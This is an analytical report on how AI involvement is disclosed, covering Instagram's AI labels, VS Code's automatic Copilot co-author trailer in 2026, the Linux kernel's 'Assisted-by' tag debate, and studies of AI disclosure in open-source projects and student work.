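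A better argument is that creators often don't know they have used AI. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, which summarizes findings from companies that work with the nonprofit, includes one unnamed platform's report that many creators didn't know they had made AI edits. Yan's first reply to Instagram fits that description. If creators can't reliably declare their AI use, a platform needs signals from the tools. Some platforms also preferred too many labels to too few in 2024, a year with many elections.

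According to the same summary, one organization found that most AI edits on a social media platform were cosmetic or artistic and didn't substantially change the meaning of the content. This is evidence against applying the label broadly, because most labels for AI editing on such a platform would mark changes that hardly matter to viewers.

Meta gave its own account in a case study that Partnership on AI published in November 2024. According to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta found that it was labeling even minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. In the case study, Meta also predicts that much or most of the content people see online will soon involve AI, a passage quoted in Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content*. If Meta is right, a label for any AI use will eventually be so common that viewers learn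 almost nothing from it.

Partnership on AI recommends focusing on "material" edits, such as making someone appear to do something they didn't do, and treats color correction and noise reduction as typically immaterial. It admits that context matters, since color correction could be used to change a politician's skin color. Metadata might record that edit as a simple adjustment, so software that read only the metadata would not detect its significance.

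Photographers mainly objected that viewers don't care which tool removed a trash can from a photo if the result is the same. That is a good argument against labeling only the AI version, but both versions may still need a label, because the trash can is missing from both. The Oversight Board's original idea of labeling misleading alterations, whatever the method, would have been more useful to viewers who want to know whether a scene looked that way.

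### How to avoid the label

The metadata trigger penalized people for using tools that recorded AI use in the file. Photographers who removed a speck with Generative Fill normally got a label when they uploaded the file. Someone who generated an entire scene in Stable Diffusion didn't, and neither did someone who uploaded a screenshot of a labeled image. According to Instagram's help page in June 2024, users did not have to label AI images themselves, though Meta would add a label if its systems detected AI.

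Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* describes the metadata as "a signal the trustworthy attach and the untrustworthy remove", and reports that many tools and tutorials help people delete it. Even honest photographers had a reason to switch to a program that didn't write the metadata. Software companies had less reason to write it, since customers might blame them for the label. One Photoshop user, SK321, complained about the label on Adobe's forum in 2024, in a thread titled *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill*, which has about 48,000 views.

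The trigger can still detect AI pictures shared by people who aren't trying to hide anything, but it misses many of them. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 pieces of AI content on Instagram and four other platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169, about a third, and Meta regularly failed to label content made with its own generators.

After Indicator ran a follow-up audit in March 2026, IPTC concluded that Instagram seemed to read the source-type code in ordinary photo metadata but not in Content Credentials. Meta's generator puts the code in ordinary metadata, while OpenAI's and Google's put it in Content Credentials. If IPTC is right, whether an honest user gets a label can depend on where a company stores the code.

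### Created and modified content in 2026

In spring 2026, Meta's help page still described the distinction the company had introduced in September 2024. If a signal from another company's tool indicated that AI had created the content, "AI info" appeared on the post. If the signal indicated only that AI had modified the content, viewers had to open the post's options to find out. Users still had to declare realistic AI-made or altered video and audio, but not images.

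Meta does not label advertisements made with its own AI tools when the changes are minor, such as resizing or color correction. Small edits are easier to exempt when the platform runs the editing tool and can record exactly what it did.

gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, describes labels on photographs that users had edited with Canva's background remover and generated images that had no label. A background remover may use AI to find the edges of a subject, but it deletes pixels without generating new ones. Such a picture could correctly carry a label that records every use of AI, but not one that records only AI-generated content in the finished work.

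On December 2, 2026, Meta extended its AI disclosure requirement to realistic AI-generated images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of posts that lack a required label and stop recommending repeat offenders to new audiences. Minimally edited images are exempt, so a photographer wouldn't have to declare a removed speck. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) gives cropping, trimming and adjusting brightness as examples of minor edits, so people could still dispute whether removing an object or replacing a sky requires a label.

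Mistakes also do more harm under the new rules, because a photographer can lose an audience as well as some credibility. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right". Creators whose posts lose reach can ask for a review or declare that they made the content with AI. If reviews are slow, a photographer with a genuine picture might find it easier to declare falsely that it was made with AI.

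## Visual Studio Code credits Copilot for human work

In April 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), began adding the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to programmers' commits, including some that contained no AI code. Programmers normally use a "Co-authored-by" line to credit a colleague. Microsoft makes both VS Code and Copilot, the AI assistant that works inside it, so it was better placed to tell whether AI had been used than Instagram, which had to work out from metadata whether a photographer had used AI.

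### Three definitions of AI involvement

The setting git.addAICoAuthor controls when VS Code adds the trailer. VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), the release notes that introduced the setting, defines three values. With "off", VS Code never adds the trailer. With "chatAndAgent", it adds one if the commit includes code from Copilot's chat or from agent mode, in which Copilot edits files itself. With "all", it also adds one for inline completions, the suggestions that appear as someone types and that they can accept with the Tab key.

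| What the programmer does | off | chatAndAgent | all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has Copilot's agent write a new module | No trailer | Trailer | Trailer |
| Accepts one comma from an inline completion | No trailer | No trailer | Trailer |
| Uses only ordinary, non-AI completion of function names | No trailer | No trailer | No trailer |
| Has the agent write a module, then commits outside VS Code | No trailer | No trailer | No trailer |

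As defined, this is an output label, because the definitions refer to code that the commit includes. They don't cover a suggestion that someone accepts and then deletes before committing. Under "all", a single character of AI-generated code is enough for a trailer. Under "chatAndAgent", the trailer depends on the kind of tool, regardless of the amount of code. Asking the chat to fix one character adds a trailer, but building half a file from inline completions doesn't.

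The results of the "all" rule also depend on how often people commit. Suppose a programmer accepts an AI suggestion in 2 percent of edits, at random. A commit of *n* edits then gets a trailer with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, about 10 percent for 5 edits and 64 percent for 50. The AI's share of the work is the same in both cases, but a programmer who makes large commits would seem to rely on Copilot far more than one who makes small ones.

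### Four releases in nine weeks

Press accounts disagree about when the trailers started, partly because Microsoft changed the default three times:

| Version | Start of public release in 2026 | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | March 4 | off |
| 1.117 | April 22 | all |
| 1.118 | April 29 | chatAndAgent |
| 1.119 | May 6 | off |

TechRadar traces the unwanted trailers to a change in March, but the setting was off in the March version. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* gives the date as April 16, when Microsoft merged the new default into its code, six days before the public release. heise's *WTF* describes "all" as the default, but heise's editors found "chatAndAgent" when they tested version 1.118. Both are correct because the default differed between versions.

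Courtney Webster, a product manager, proposed the switch to "all", and Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team approved it without any notice to users, according to *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* (Rudra, 2026). A notice appeared a week after the release in *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (VS Code, 2026), under the heading "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default". It wasn't among the highlights at the top, and it mentioned only chat and agent workflows, so it didn't explain the trailers that users had received for inline completions under 1.117.

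### A bug and a policy

Two problems produced the unwanted trailers. One was a bug that made VS Code credit Copilot with some completions that came from elsewhere. Editors offered completions long before language models, for instance by listing the functions a project defines, and these still work with AI turned off. That would explain why people found the trailer even after disabling every AI feature. In those cases, the trailer is a false disclosure under any labeling rule.

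Microsoft said on GitHub that testing had not found the bug. Windows Central reports a comment in which Vasyura confirmed that testers had caught it and that it shipped anyway. These accounts conflict, and which one is true affects how much blame Microsoft deserves, but not what the trailers meant.

The other problem was the policy of counting every inline completion. In the Hacker News forum thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, the programmer adithyassekhar first complained of getting the trailer without using Copilot. After some experiments, adithyassekhar traced it to an accepted inline suggestion that fixed a typo in a list of changes, and found that even one comma was enough to add the trailer. Another user, dhimmel, got the trailer after autocomplete changed one variable name, and objected that by this standard every tool that automatically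 reformats code should be a co-author too.

In these cases AI did contribute something to the commit, so fixing the bug would have changed nothing. The trailer misled readers because it used the word "co-authored" and applied to the whole commit, even though Copilot might have supplied only one of 20,000 characters.

It isn't always clear which problem caused a particular trailer. Rudra describes a developer who discarded a commit message Copilot had written, wrote a new one by hand, and still found Copilot in the log. This looks like a process label that remained after the AI's output was discarded. But bcye, a user in adithyassekhar's thread, tested this and found that autocomplete triggered the trailer and generating a commit message didn't. The developer may have accepted a completion somewhere in the code or run into the bug.

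An auditor would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The trailer contains only Copilot's name and an email address, not the editor's version, the setting or the feature used. The line is the same whether an agent wrote a module, a person accepted a suggested comma, or a bug added the line by mistake. The commit's date helps a little, but Microsoft releases VS Code gradually and people update at different times, so a commit from mid-May could still have come from version 1.117.

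### Correcting a published commit

Programmers can usually check a commit message before they save it. But Rudra reports that VS Code added the trailer after the author had finished the message, so it never appeared in the message editor. According to heise, some users deleted the line by hand and found it back in place after publishing. adithyassekhar noticed it only after opening a pull request, a request for a project to accept a set of changes.

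If the commit is still on the programmer's own computer, a single command can replace its message. Changing the message after publication is much harder, because Git identifies each commit by a hash computed from its contents, its message and the previous commit's hash. A new message therefore changes the hash of that commit and every later one. If 40 later commits build on the one with the false trailer, removing that line replaces all 41. Everyone with a copy of the project then has to switch to the new history, links to the old hashes no longer point into it, and anyone who signed the old commits has to sign again.

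This happened on at least one substantial project, the IVAS voice and audio codec from 3GPP, which develops standards for mobile phone networks. A developer opened a work item, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, just to remove the Copilot line from one commit.

Many teams would reasonably leave one wrong line in place to avoid the disruption of correcting it. But people who work alone can rewrite their history whenever they like. In adithyassekhar's thread, jb_briant felt "exposed" by the trailers that Anthropic's Claude added, and described rewriting the entire history of commits made with Claude's help. So false trailers are likely to survive in shared projects, while the owner of a small project can easily remove true ones.

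Storing the information outside the commit message can make it easier to correct. spinellis.gr's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes that AI tools describe their work either in the message or in Git notes, which Git attaches to a commit separately. Someone can edit a note without changing the commit's hash. But Git doesn't normally transfer notes when people publish or copy a project, so accurate notes could easily be lost too.

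### What developers feared

Many complaints were about what an employer might conclude. Windows Central quotes a user, PufPufPuf2, who never wanted these trailers and worried that appearing to use an AI tool the company had not approved "could cost people their jobs". The Decoder reports similar concerns about companies with strict AI policies, and about copyright. In *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, a thread on the FreeBSD operating system's forum, a poster asked whether later commits would have to revoke the co-authorship explicitly, or whether it was permanent, like a license.

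None of these accounts mentions anyone who actually lost a job or the rights to their code. The worry about jobs is still plausible, since a manager who searched a project for "Copilot" would find the false trailers along with the true ones. The worry about ownership seems weaker because adding a name to a commit message doesn't transfer copyright, though someone might cite the line in a dispute about who wrote the code.

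The Decoder reports that many users also suspected Microsoft of trying to inflate Copilot's usage figures. Vasyura apologized for enabling the feature without enough checking, denied any ill intent, and said that some customers expect this kind of attribution and many similar tools provide it. These accounts include no evidence that Microsoft used the trailers to measure adoption.

### "Co-author" or "assisted"

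The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft for contributors to its software, defines a co-author as another person who "contributed meaningfully to the work". Copilot isn't a person, and adding a comma is hardly a meaningful contribution. Co-authors can also answer questions about the code and take responsibility for its faults. One commenter in adithyassekhar's thread argued that if Copilot is credited for a comma, it should also have to respond when the software breaks at 2 a.m.

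"Assisted-by", which the Linux kernel project uses for AI tools, is a weaker claim. It would be true of a commit in which AI only renamed a variable, but also of one that an agent wrote from start to finish, where it would understate what the AI did. Meta's "AI info" label has the same drawback.

Adding detail would help more than changing the verb. Ryabitsev (2026), a kernel developer, showed on the project's mailing list how an agent could write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", so that reviewers know what the language model was used for. The spinellis.gr proposal has a similar field for the AI's role, with values such as "bug-fixing", and another for the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Token counts are a poor guide to what remains in the code. One of the proposal's examples records 2,979 tokens of output and quotes a response that describes changing a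 height from 10 pixels to 12.

### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft returned the setting to "off" in version 1.119 and made VS Code respect the switch that disables AI features. It also promised never to credit AI for changes unrelated to it, to require users' consent before adding a trailer, whatever the default, and to replace "Co-authored-by" with "Assisted-by" for AI agents.

The first promise addresses the bug, and the 1.119 changes at least cover people who have AI turned off. The promise doesn't address the accepted comma, which is related to AI, or change existing commits.

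Consent would prevent the surprise, and if VS Code asked at each commit, the author could catch a mistake before publishing it. But a programmer who wanted to hide AI use could refuse, so the trailer would partly be a self-declaration. If VS Code asked only once, people might agree and forget, and a later bug could again add false trailers without their noticing.

The new wording would make the trailer accurate for small contributions, but it would not distinguish them from large ones or stop VS Code from adding the trailer to code with no AI in it.

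Microsoft does not seem to have announced the release of the consent step or the new wording. Neither *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) nor *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026) mentions them. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't shipped by mid-May, because the 1.119 notes also leave out the return to "off".

### The case for automatic trailers

adithyassekhar's complaint is, oddly, a good argument for automatic trailers. A programmer sincerely denied using Copilot, the editor had recorded otherwise, and the editor turned out to be right. Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and hardly anyone will remember it by the time they commit. An automatic trailer doesn't depend on memory, or on the author's willingness to admit to using AI. In the FreeBSD forum thread, one poster wondered whether some of the people complaining had been quietly concealing their AI use.

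Automatic records can also be much more informative than VS Code's single line. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has a version of Copilot that works on tasks by itself on GitHub's servers. As GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains, each of its commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, with a permanent link to the full log of the session. The credit matches the work, since the agent did write the commit, and an auditor with access to the log can check. (If people later rewrite the agent's code, the commit will still name Copilot, and finding out what remains requires tracking individual lines.)

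Someone who wants to hide Copilot's work can also easily avoid VS Code's trailer by turning the setting off or committing from the command line, where VS Code adds nothing. Automatic trailers therefore work best for people who don't object to disclosure but would otherwise forget it. For them, VS Code could fill in the trailer before the commit, name the feature they used, and show the line in the message editor so they can correct it. Penligent, a security company that criticized the April change, considers recording AI's role in code a reasonable goal but thinks attribution should have been an explicit decision that the user could review.

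## The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag and what developers disclose

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, began asking for an "Assisted-by" trailer on AI-assisted code shortly before Microsoft promised to adopt the same wording in VS Code. Kernel developers send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide whether to accept them. They argued about the trailer, which they call a tag, for most of 2026 and decided in October to stop requiring it.

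### Two documents with different triggers

The tag came out of the project's Maintainers Summit in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the consensus was that a person must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin promised to put this in writing but didn't commit to enforcing it. The resulting page, *AI Coding Assistants*, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model they had used.

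Another patch, *[PATCH] docs*, put a stronger version of the rule in the project's guide to submitting patches. Anyone who used "any sort of advanced coding tool" to create a patch had to add the tag, and leaving it out could "impede the acceptance" of the work. The tag is a process label with no minimum amount of use, although contributors don't have to list basic tools such as compilers and text editors.

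A second document has a different trigger. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when "a meaningful amount of content" in a contribution came from a tool and not from one of the people who signed off on it. That is an output label with a vague threshold. The two rules give different answers in several cases:

| What happened | Tag rule | Guidelines |
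|---|---|---|
| An AI completion finishes a variable name | Tag, if read literally | Out of scope |
| A chatbot writes a new function that sorts list entries | Tag | In scope |
| An AI assistant writes a file and the developer cleans it up by hand | Tag | In scope |
| A developer deletes an AI draft and writes the code alone | Tag | Probably out of scope |
| An AI tool finds a bug and a person writes the fix | Unclear | Mention the tool in the changelog |

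Under the guidelines, the VS Code users who got a trailer for one comma would not have needed one. The guidelines exempt spelling corrections, completion of names and common boilerplate, reformatting, and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable. Renaming a variable can alter hundreds of lines, so the exemption depends on how much judgment a change involves, not how much text it affects.

The line between what is in and out of scope isn't perfectly consistent. Scripts for Coccinelle, a program that applies one rule-based change across many files, are in scope even though the changes they make can be as mechanical as renaming a variable. A changelog (the message that explains a patch) is also in scope if AI translated it, even though its ideas come entirely from the contributor, so for translations AI wording alone is enough.

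The file that someone cleaned up by hand is the hardest case. "Cleaned up" suggests that much of the AI's code remains, and if so, an output label clearly applies. But the example doesn't specify how much has to remain, and a developer could keep the file's structure while rewriting every line. The guidelines advise contributors who are in doubt to assume that the rules apply, so the safe course is to disclose the file's origin.

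Under the guidelines, a contributor should mention a tool in the changelog even if it only found the bug and left nothing in the patch. This gives credit and lets other developers know about useful tools. It is the document's one small rule about process rather than output. The rule doesn't need a threshold, because "found with this tool" can't be mistaken for a statement about who wrote the code.

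The guidelines also suggest disclosing the tools, the prompts or a summary of them, the parts of the patch the tools affected, and how the contributor tested the result. A contributor who did this would give reviewers far more information than a tag could.

### The July dispute

On July 1, 2026, kernel maintainer Christian Brauner proposed removing model names from the tag, so that "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus" would become "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). Brauner complained that the project's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies. Brauner would have preferred no disclosure rule at all, since most people outside the core group ignored it. Theodore Ts'o gave another reason to drop the names: some developers might be testing unreleased products whose names weren't public.

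The next day, Jeff Layton sent a patch that would have deleted the requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked Layton not to, because the tag was already useful for many patches. Lorenzo Stoakes agreed that some information was better than none, and pointed out that the kernel's rules aren't all worthless just because people break every one of them.

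Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 commits with the "Assisted-by" tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5 percent of the total. Nobody knew how incomplete this information was. Corbet wanted the project to either enforce the tagging rule seriously or drop it.

Whether enforcement could work depended on why contributors left out the tag. In Corbet's experience, they often didn't know the rule, and when asked about their code they tended to apologize and add tags from then on. But Vlastimil Babka had seen some people apparently deny using AI despite many signs of it, and a maintainer couldn't prove otherwise. Babka thought the rule penalized people who disclosed, so they would stop disclosing. Laurent Pinchart replied that concealing AI use also hurts contributors, because maintainers will trust them less. This deters regular contributors, who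 need maintainers' trust for years, more than someone who wants a single patch accepted.

David Hildenbrand objected that the tag conveyed too little. Hildenbrand argued that if a developer tells an AI exactly what to type, the tag is no more useful than "Assisted-by: vim", which would credit a text editor. Hildenbrand wanted a note after the tag, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

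On July 7, Hildenbrand drafted a rule that would have required the tag, with a brief description of how AI was used, when a contributor used it to generate "significant portions of code, comments, or patch descriptions". This would have brought the tag much closer to the guidelines, since accepting a comma from an AI would no longer have counted. But "significant" is as vague as "meaningful", and the draft did not specify whether the generated portions had to remain after editing. In another message in the thread, a participant asked what level of assistance should require a tag, and distinguished a patch that an AI wrote in one attempt from one that the contributor had then carefully reviewed.

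Brauner's narrower change had the widest support. On July 22, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated it again and asked for signs of a consensus. Corbet also said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before accepting them. The finished commit then lacks a disclosure that the contributor made, and an auditor who saw only that commit would wrongly blame the contributor. The 5 percent figure therefore undercounted the contributors who complied.

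By September, a copy of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gave the tag as "Assisted-by: LLM", optionally followed by the names of specialized analysis tools. The tag no longer included model names, but the page didn't include Hildenbrand's threshold or the note on how the contributor had used AI, so the tag still didn't distinguish small contributions from large ones.

### What maintainers wanted the information for

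Layton's third objection, that the purpose was unclear, got several answers. They call for different kinds of label.

Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart wanted to know how to review a patch, and Pinchart also used the information to decide how soon to review it. Neither cared about statistics. Both uses depend on how much of the patch its author might not understand. A process label is a poor guide to this, since it also covers a developer who dictated every line. An output label is better, but it doesn't show whether the contributor studied an AI-written function closely or copied it without reading it. Hildenbrand's notes on how people used the AI are the best guide of the three, if contributors write them honestly.

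A reviewer needs this information only while the patch is under review. Brauner asked why it should be in the permanent history, and suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rules. Others proposed putting it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches and isn't stored in Git. Stoakes preferred a tag because people can search for it and are less likely to miss it than a sentence in a paragraph.

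Corbet remembered two other reasons from earlier discussions, both of which do need a permanent record. If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, the project could find the commits that might contain infringing code. If a model turned out to favor a certain kind of security flaw, developers could check its work. A process label would identify the commits to check, but someone would then have to find out which of the AI's lines were still in the kernel. Both searches also depend on the model's name, because with a tag that read only "LLM", a ruling against one company would have implicated every tagged commit.

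Stoakes also hoped the tags would provide some data on how often AI-assisted patches cause bugs. Missing tags would distort any comparison with other patches. Suppose AI helped with 30 percent of commits but only a third of those have tags, and 10 percent of AI-assisted commits later need a fix, compared with 5 percent of the rest. About 6.1 percent of untagged commits would then need a fix, because some of them are AI-assisted. AI-assisted code would seem 1.6 times as likely as other code to need a fix, when it is actually twice as likely. If people who add tags are also more careful programmers, the measured difference would shrink further.

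The "Assisted-by" tag can at least show the minimum number of commits that involved AI. In September, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the project, joked that AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted that the kernel already had a tag that could settle the matter. Counting tags would have shown how many commits certainly involved AI, but it couldn't have ruled out AI use in the others.

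### "Signed-off-by" and responsibility

The kernel already records who is responsible for a patch in its "Signed-off-by" lines, so it doesn't need an AI label for that. Every contributor must add this line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. Maintainers who pass the patch along add their own lines below it.

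The kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line because only humans can legally make the certification it represents. The person submitting the patch must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the license, and take full responsibility for it. These duties are the same if the AI tag is missing or wrong, so a contributor who denies using a chatbot is still responsible for the code it generated.

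This makes the signature much harder to game than either kind of AI label. Developers can't get around it by paraphrasing the AI's code or using a chatbot on a phone. It also has no threshold to argue about. In a 2025 exchange on the mailing list, Dan Williams argued that the author is the person to blame, and that kernel developers had long dealt with faulty tools without recording their versions in Git. Steven Rostedt answered that blame wasn't the point, because if several developers used the same AI agent and their code had similar bugs, their separate signatures wouldn't reveal that they had all used that agent.

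A signature also doesn't show that the signer understands the code, and it deters carelessness only in people with something to lose. Stoakes expected newcomers to eventually start with no trust and have to earn it. Jori Koolstra wanted maintainers to be free to ignore patches that looked like low-quality AI output without defending the decision. That would save time, but it would hurt beginners whose honest work resembles a chatbot's.

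Licensing is the weakest point because developers can truthfully certify the origin of code they wrote, but usually can't find out whether a model has reproduced somebody else's. The guidelines partly reflect this difficulty by allowing maintainers to ask how a model was trained. The signature determines who must deal with a licensing problem but doesn't prevent one.

### From the commit to the cover letter

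In October 2026, Levin, who had written the original policy, proposed removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the reasoning. About 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release had the tag, but developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. The tagged share had doubled since Corbet's count, but that could reflect better compliance, more AI use, or both.

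If AI helped with 30 percent of those commits, about 22 percent of the untagged ones involved it. A reviewer who checked untagged commits less carefully, assuming they involved no AI, would often have been wrong. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing it.

Pinchart objected that the project still needed clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that the kernel wouldn't make "stupid rules" against using particular tools, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers to make developers prove they understood their programs. This is a reasonable argument against a ban, but the tag didn't ban anything. The argument is relevant to disclosure only because the guidelines let maintainers reject tool-generated work outright, so a contributor who discloses using a tool can face a ban from an individual maintainer.

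Maintainers still want to know how a contributor created a patch after the decision, according to a report from the 2026 Maintainers Summit quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. They agreed that this doesn't have to be in the changelog, and the suggestion was to put it in the cover letter. The guidelines on tool-generated content also remain in force. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), is therefore misleading. As of October 16, Levin's patch had the support of several prominent maintainers but wasn't yet part of the kernel, so the published page still included the request for "Assisted-by: LLM".

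The plan suits reviewers, who get the information when they need it and in more detail than a tag provides, but it is worse for auditors. According to the blog post, nobody will be able to easily tell whether AI introduced a defect. That was already true of the roughly 90 percent of commits without a tag, but for the rest an auditor will now have to search old emails for a cover letter that may not mention AI in any standard way.

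Torvalds had also lost interest in pointing out AI's role. In *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026), his November 8 announcement of a test release, he wrote that AI fixes had driven much of the release and that in future "we can just take it for granted." If a tag applied to nearly every patch, it would have the same problem as Meta's label and give reviewers little help in choosing which patches to examine closely.

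### Disclosure rules in other projects

Some projects already kept AI disclosure out of the commit. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to credit it in commit trailers such as "Assisted-by" or "Co-authored-by".

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for such rules in the 1,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub that met their criteria. They searched contribution guidelines for AI terms, checked the matches by hand, and found 118 projects with an AI policy:

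| Policy | Projects | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI-assisted contributions | 60 | 51% |
| Permits them without encouragement | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids them | 26 | 22% |
| Requires disclosure | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a person to oversee the work | 88 | 74% |

More projects thus required humans to take responsibility than required disclosure, which fits the kernel's reliance on signatures. Only 6 percent of the 1,000 projects required disclosure, and that figure may be slightly too high. Hora and Robbes count Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, as requiring disclosure, but the sentence they quote from its policy only encourages it.

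The projects disagree about what should trigger disclosure. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose "all AI usage in any form", including which tool they used and how much it helped. Other projects require disclosure only when the AI output in a contribution passes a threshold, such as a "substantial part" or a "significant portion", which Hora and Robbes criticize as too vague. Four projects explicitly waive disclosure. One of them, the database ClickHouse, regards AI as a normal tool like a keyboard, which is close to Torvalds's position.

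The project picoclaw replaces the yes-or-no question with three levels, and every pull request has to state one:

| Level | Who did what |
|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it |
| Mostly AI-generated | AI produced the draft, and the contributor modified it significantly |
| Mostly human-written | The contributor led, with AI suggestions or none at all |

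This scale works well when a contributor has accepted only a comma from an AI, since "mostly human-written" is true and nobody would read it as crediting AI with the whole change. Because everyone has to choose a level, a missing statement means only that the contributor broke the rule. The label also attracts less suspicion than a tag that singles out AI users.

The scale is less precise at its boundaries. An AI draft with a few small corrections falls between the first two levels. The third level deliberately combines people who used no AI with people who took its suggestions, so it can't serve as a process label. A developer who discarded a complete AI draft and wrote the code alone could truthfully choose the third level. That would probably suit a reviewer, but an auditor investigating a model's influence would miss the case.

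### Openly credited AI in public commits

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) used a classifier to sort the messages of 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub projects by how they mentioned AI. Explicit credit, such as "generated by Claude", appeared in 29.5 percent, looser acknowledgment of help in 1 percent, and a bare mention of a tool in 64.8 percent. Kraishan concludes that AI use is widespread but that developers are strategic about admitting it.

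The sample can't support that conclusion, because the 29.5 percent is a share of messages that mention AI, not of AI-assisted work. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms, so it is unsurprising that 95.2 percent of them mention AI. Developers who used AI without saying so, who matter most for measuring concealment, rarely appear in the sample. The "bare mention" group also includes messages such as "Adding Copilot support", which describe a feature of the software and may involve no AI help.

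The same problem affects the comparison between tools. Explicit credit appeared in 80.5 percent of the messages that named Claude and 9 percent of those that named Copilot. Kraishan attributes this to different cultures among the tools' users. A simpler explanation is that Claude could add a credit line itself, as the programmer who felt "exposed" by such lines found, while many messages naming Copilot in this period were about integrating it. If so, the difference reflects the software's defaults and the search terms more than the users' candor.

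Kraishan also examined how people responded, which bears on Babka's claim that disclosure is penalized. The study compared 311 pull requests that openly credited AI with 2,897 that merely mentioned a tool:

| Measure | Explicit credit | Bare mention |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of comments | 3.68 | 3.05 |
| Share of comments that contained questions | 38.4% | 31.2% |
| Average number of reviews | 1.69 | 1.45 |
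| Average sentiment, from −1 to +1 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

The first two differences are 21 and 23 percent, but both are small compared with the variation between pull requests (0.08 and 0.18 standard deviations). The difference in reviews wasn't statistically significant, and the tone was almost neutral in both groups. This is mildly reassuring for people who disclose, but the AI-written changes are compared with a group that includes ordinary changes to AI features. The relevant comparison would be with similar AI-written changes whose authors didn't disclose the AI use.

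The results may not apply to the kernel either. Kraishan describes limiting the sample to projects with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity on GitHub, but according to the paper's summary, 92.8 percent of the commits came from projects with fewer. Small projects have few unfamiliar contributors to screen. A kernel maintainer with a long queue may leave a disclosed AI patch until last, which wouldn't show up as a hostile comment.

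### Naming a tool without naming its contribution

Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, studied a setting where everyone was under the same instruction to disclose. They examined 23,065 commits in 203 student projects from a graduate course at Cornell Tech on building interactive devices, which ran in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Students had to cite AI tools as they would cite borrowed code. The team searched the students' project descriptions for the names of AI tools, and then for sentences that credited a tool with a specific contribution:

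| Year | Projects that named an AI tool | Projects that credited a specific contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0% | 0% |
| 2023 | 36% | 23% |
| 2025 | 66% | 42% |

In 2025, about a third of the projects that named a tool didn't explain what it had contributed. A line such as "Copilot was used for coding" satisfies a process rule, but a teacher can't tell from it whether the student wrote most of the program. Parreira and colleagues blame disclosure norms more than concealment, because the norms assume separate, identifiable acts of AI use and students now work with AI continuously.

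Part of the gap may come from students building AI into their devices, since the search terms included tools such as Llama and Whisper. A description of a talking lamp might name its speech recognition model even if there was no AI contribution to the code to report. The median project in 2025 named eight tools, which seems like a lot for coding help alone.

The figures also miss students who used AI without naming it. Only 36 percent of the 2023 class's projects named a tool, yet in the team's earlier interviews with groups from that class, every group reported using generative AI, and most had used it more than they had disclosed. The interviewed groups may not have been typical, but this suggests that students often left out AI use even in a course that allowed it and required them to cite it.

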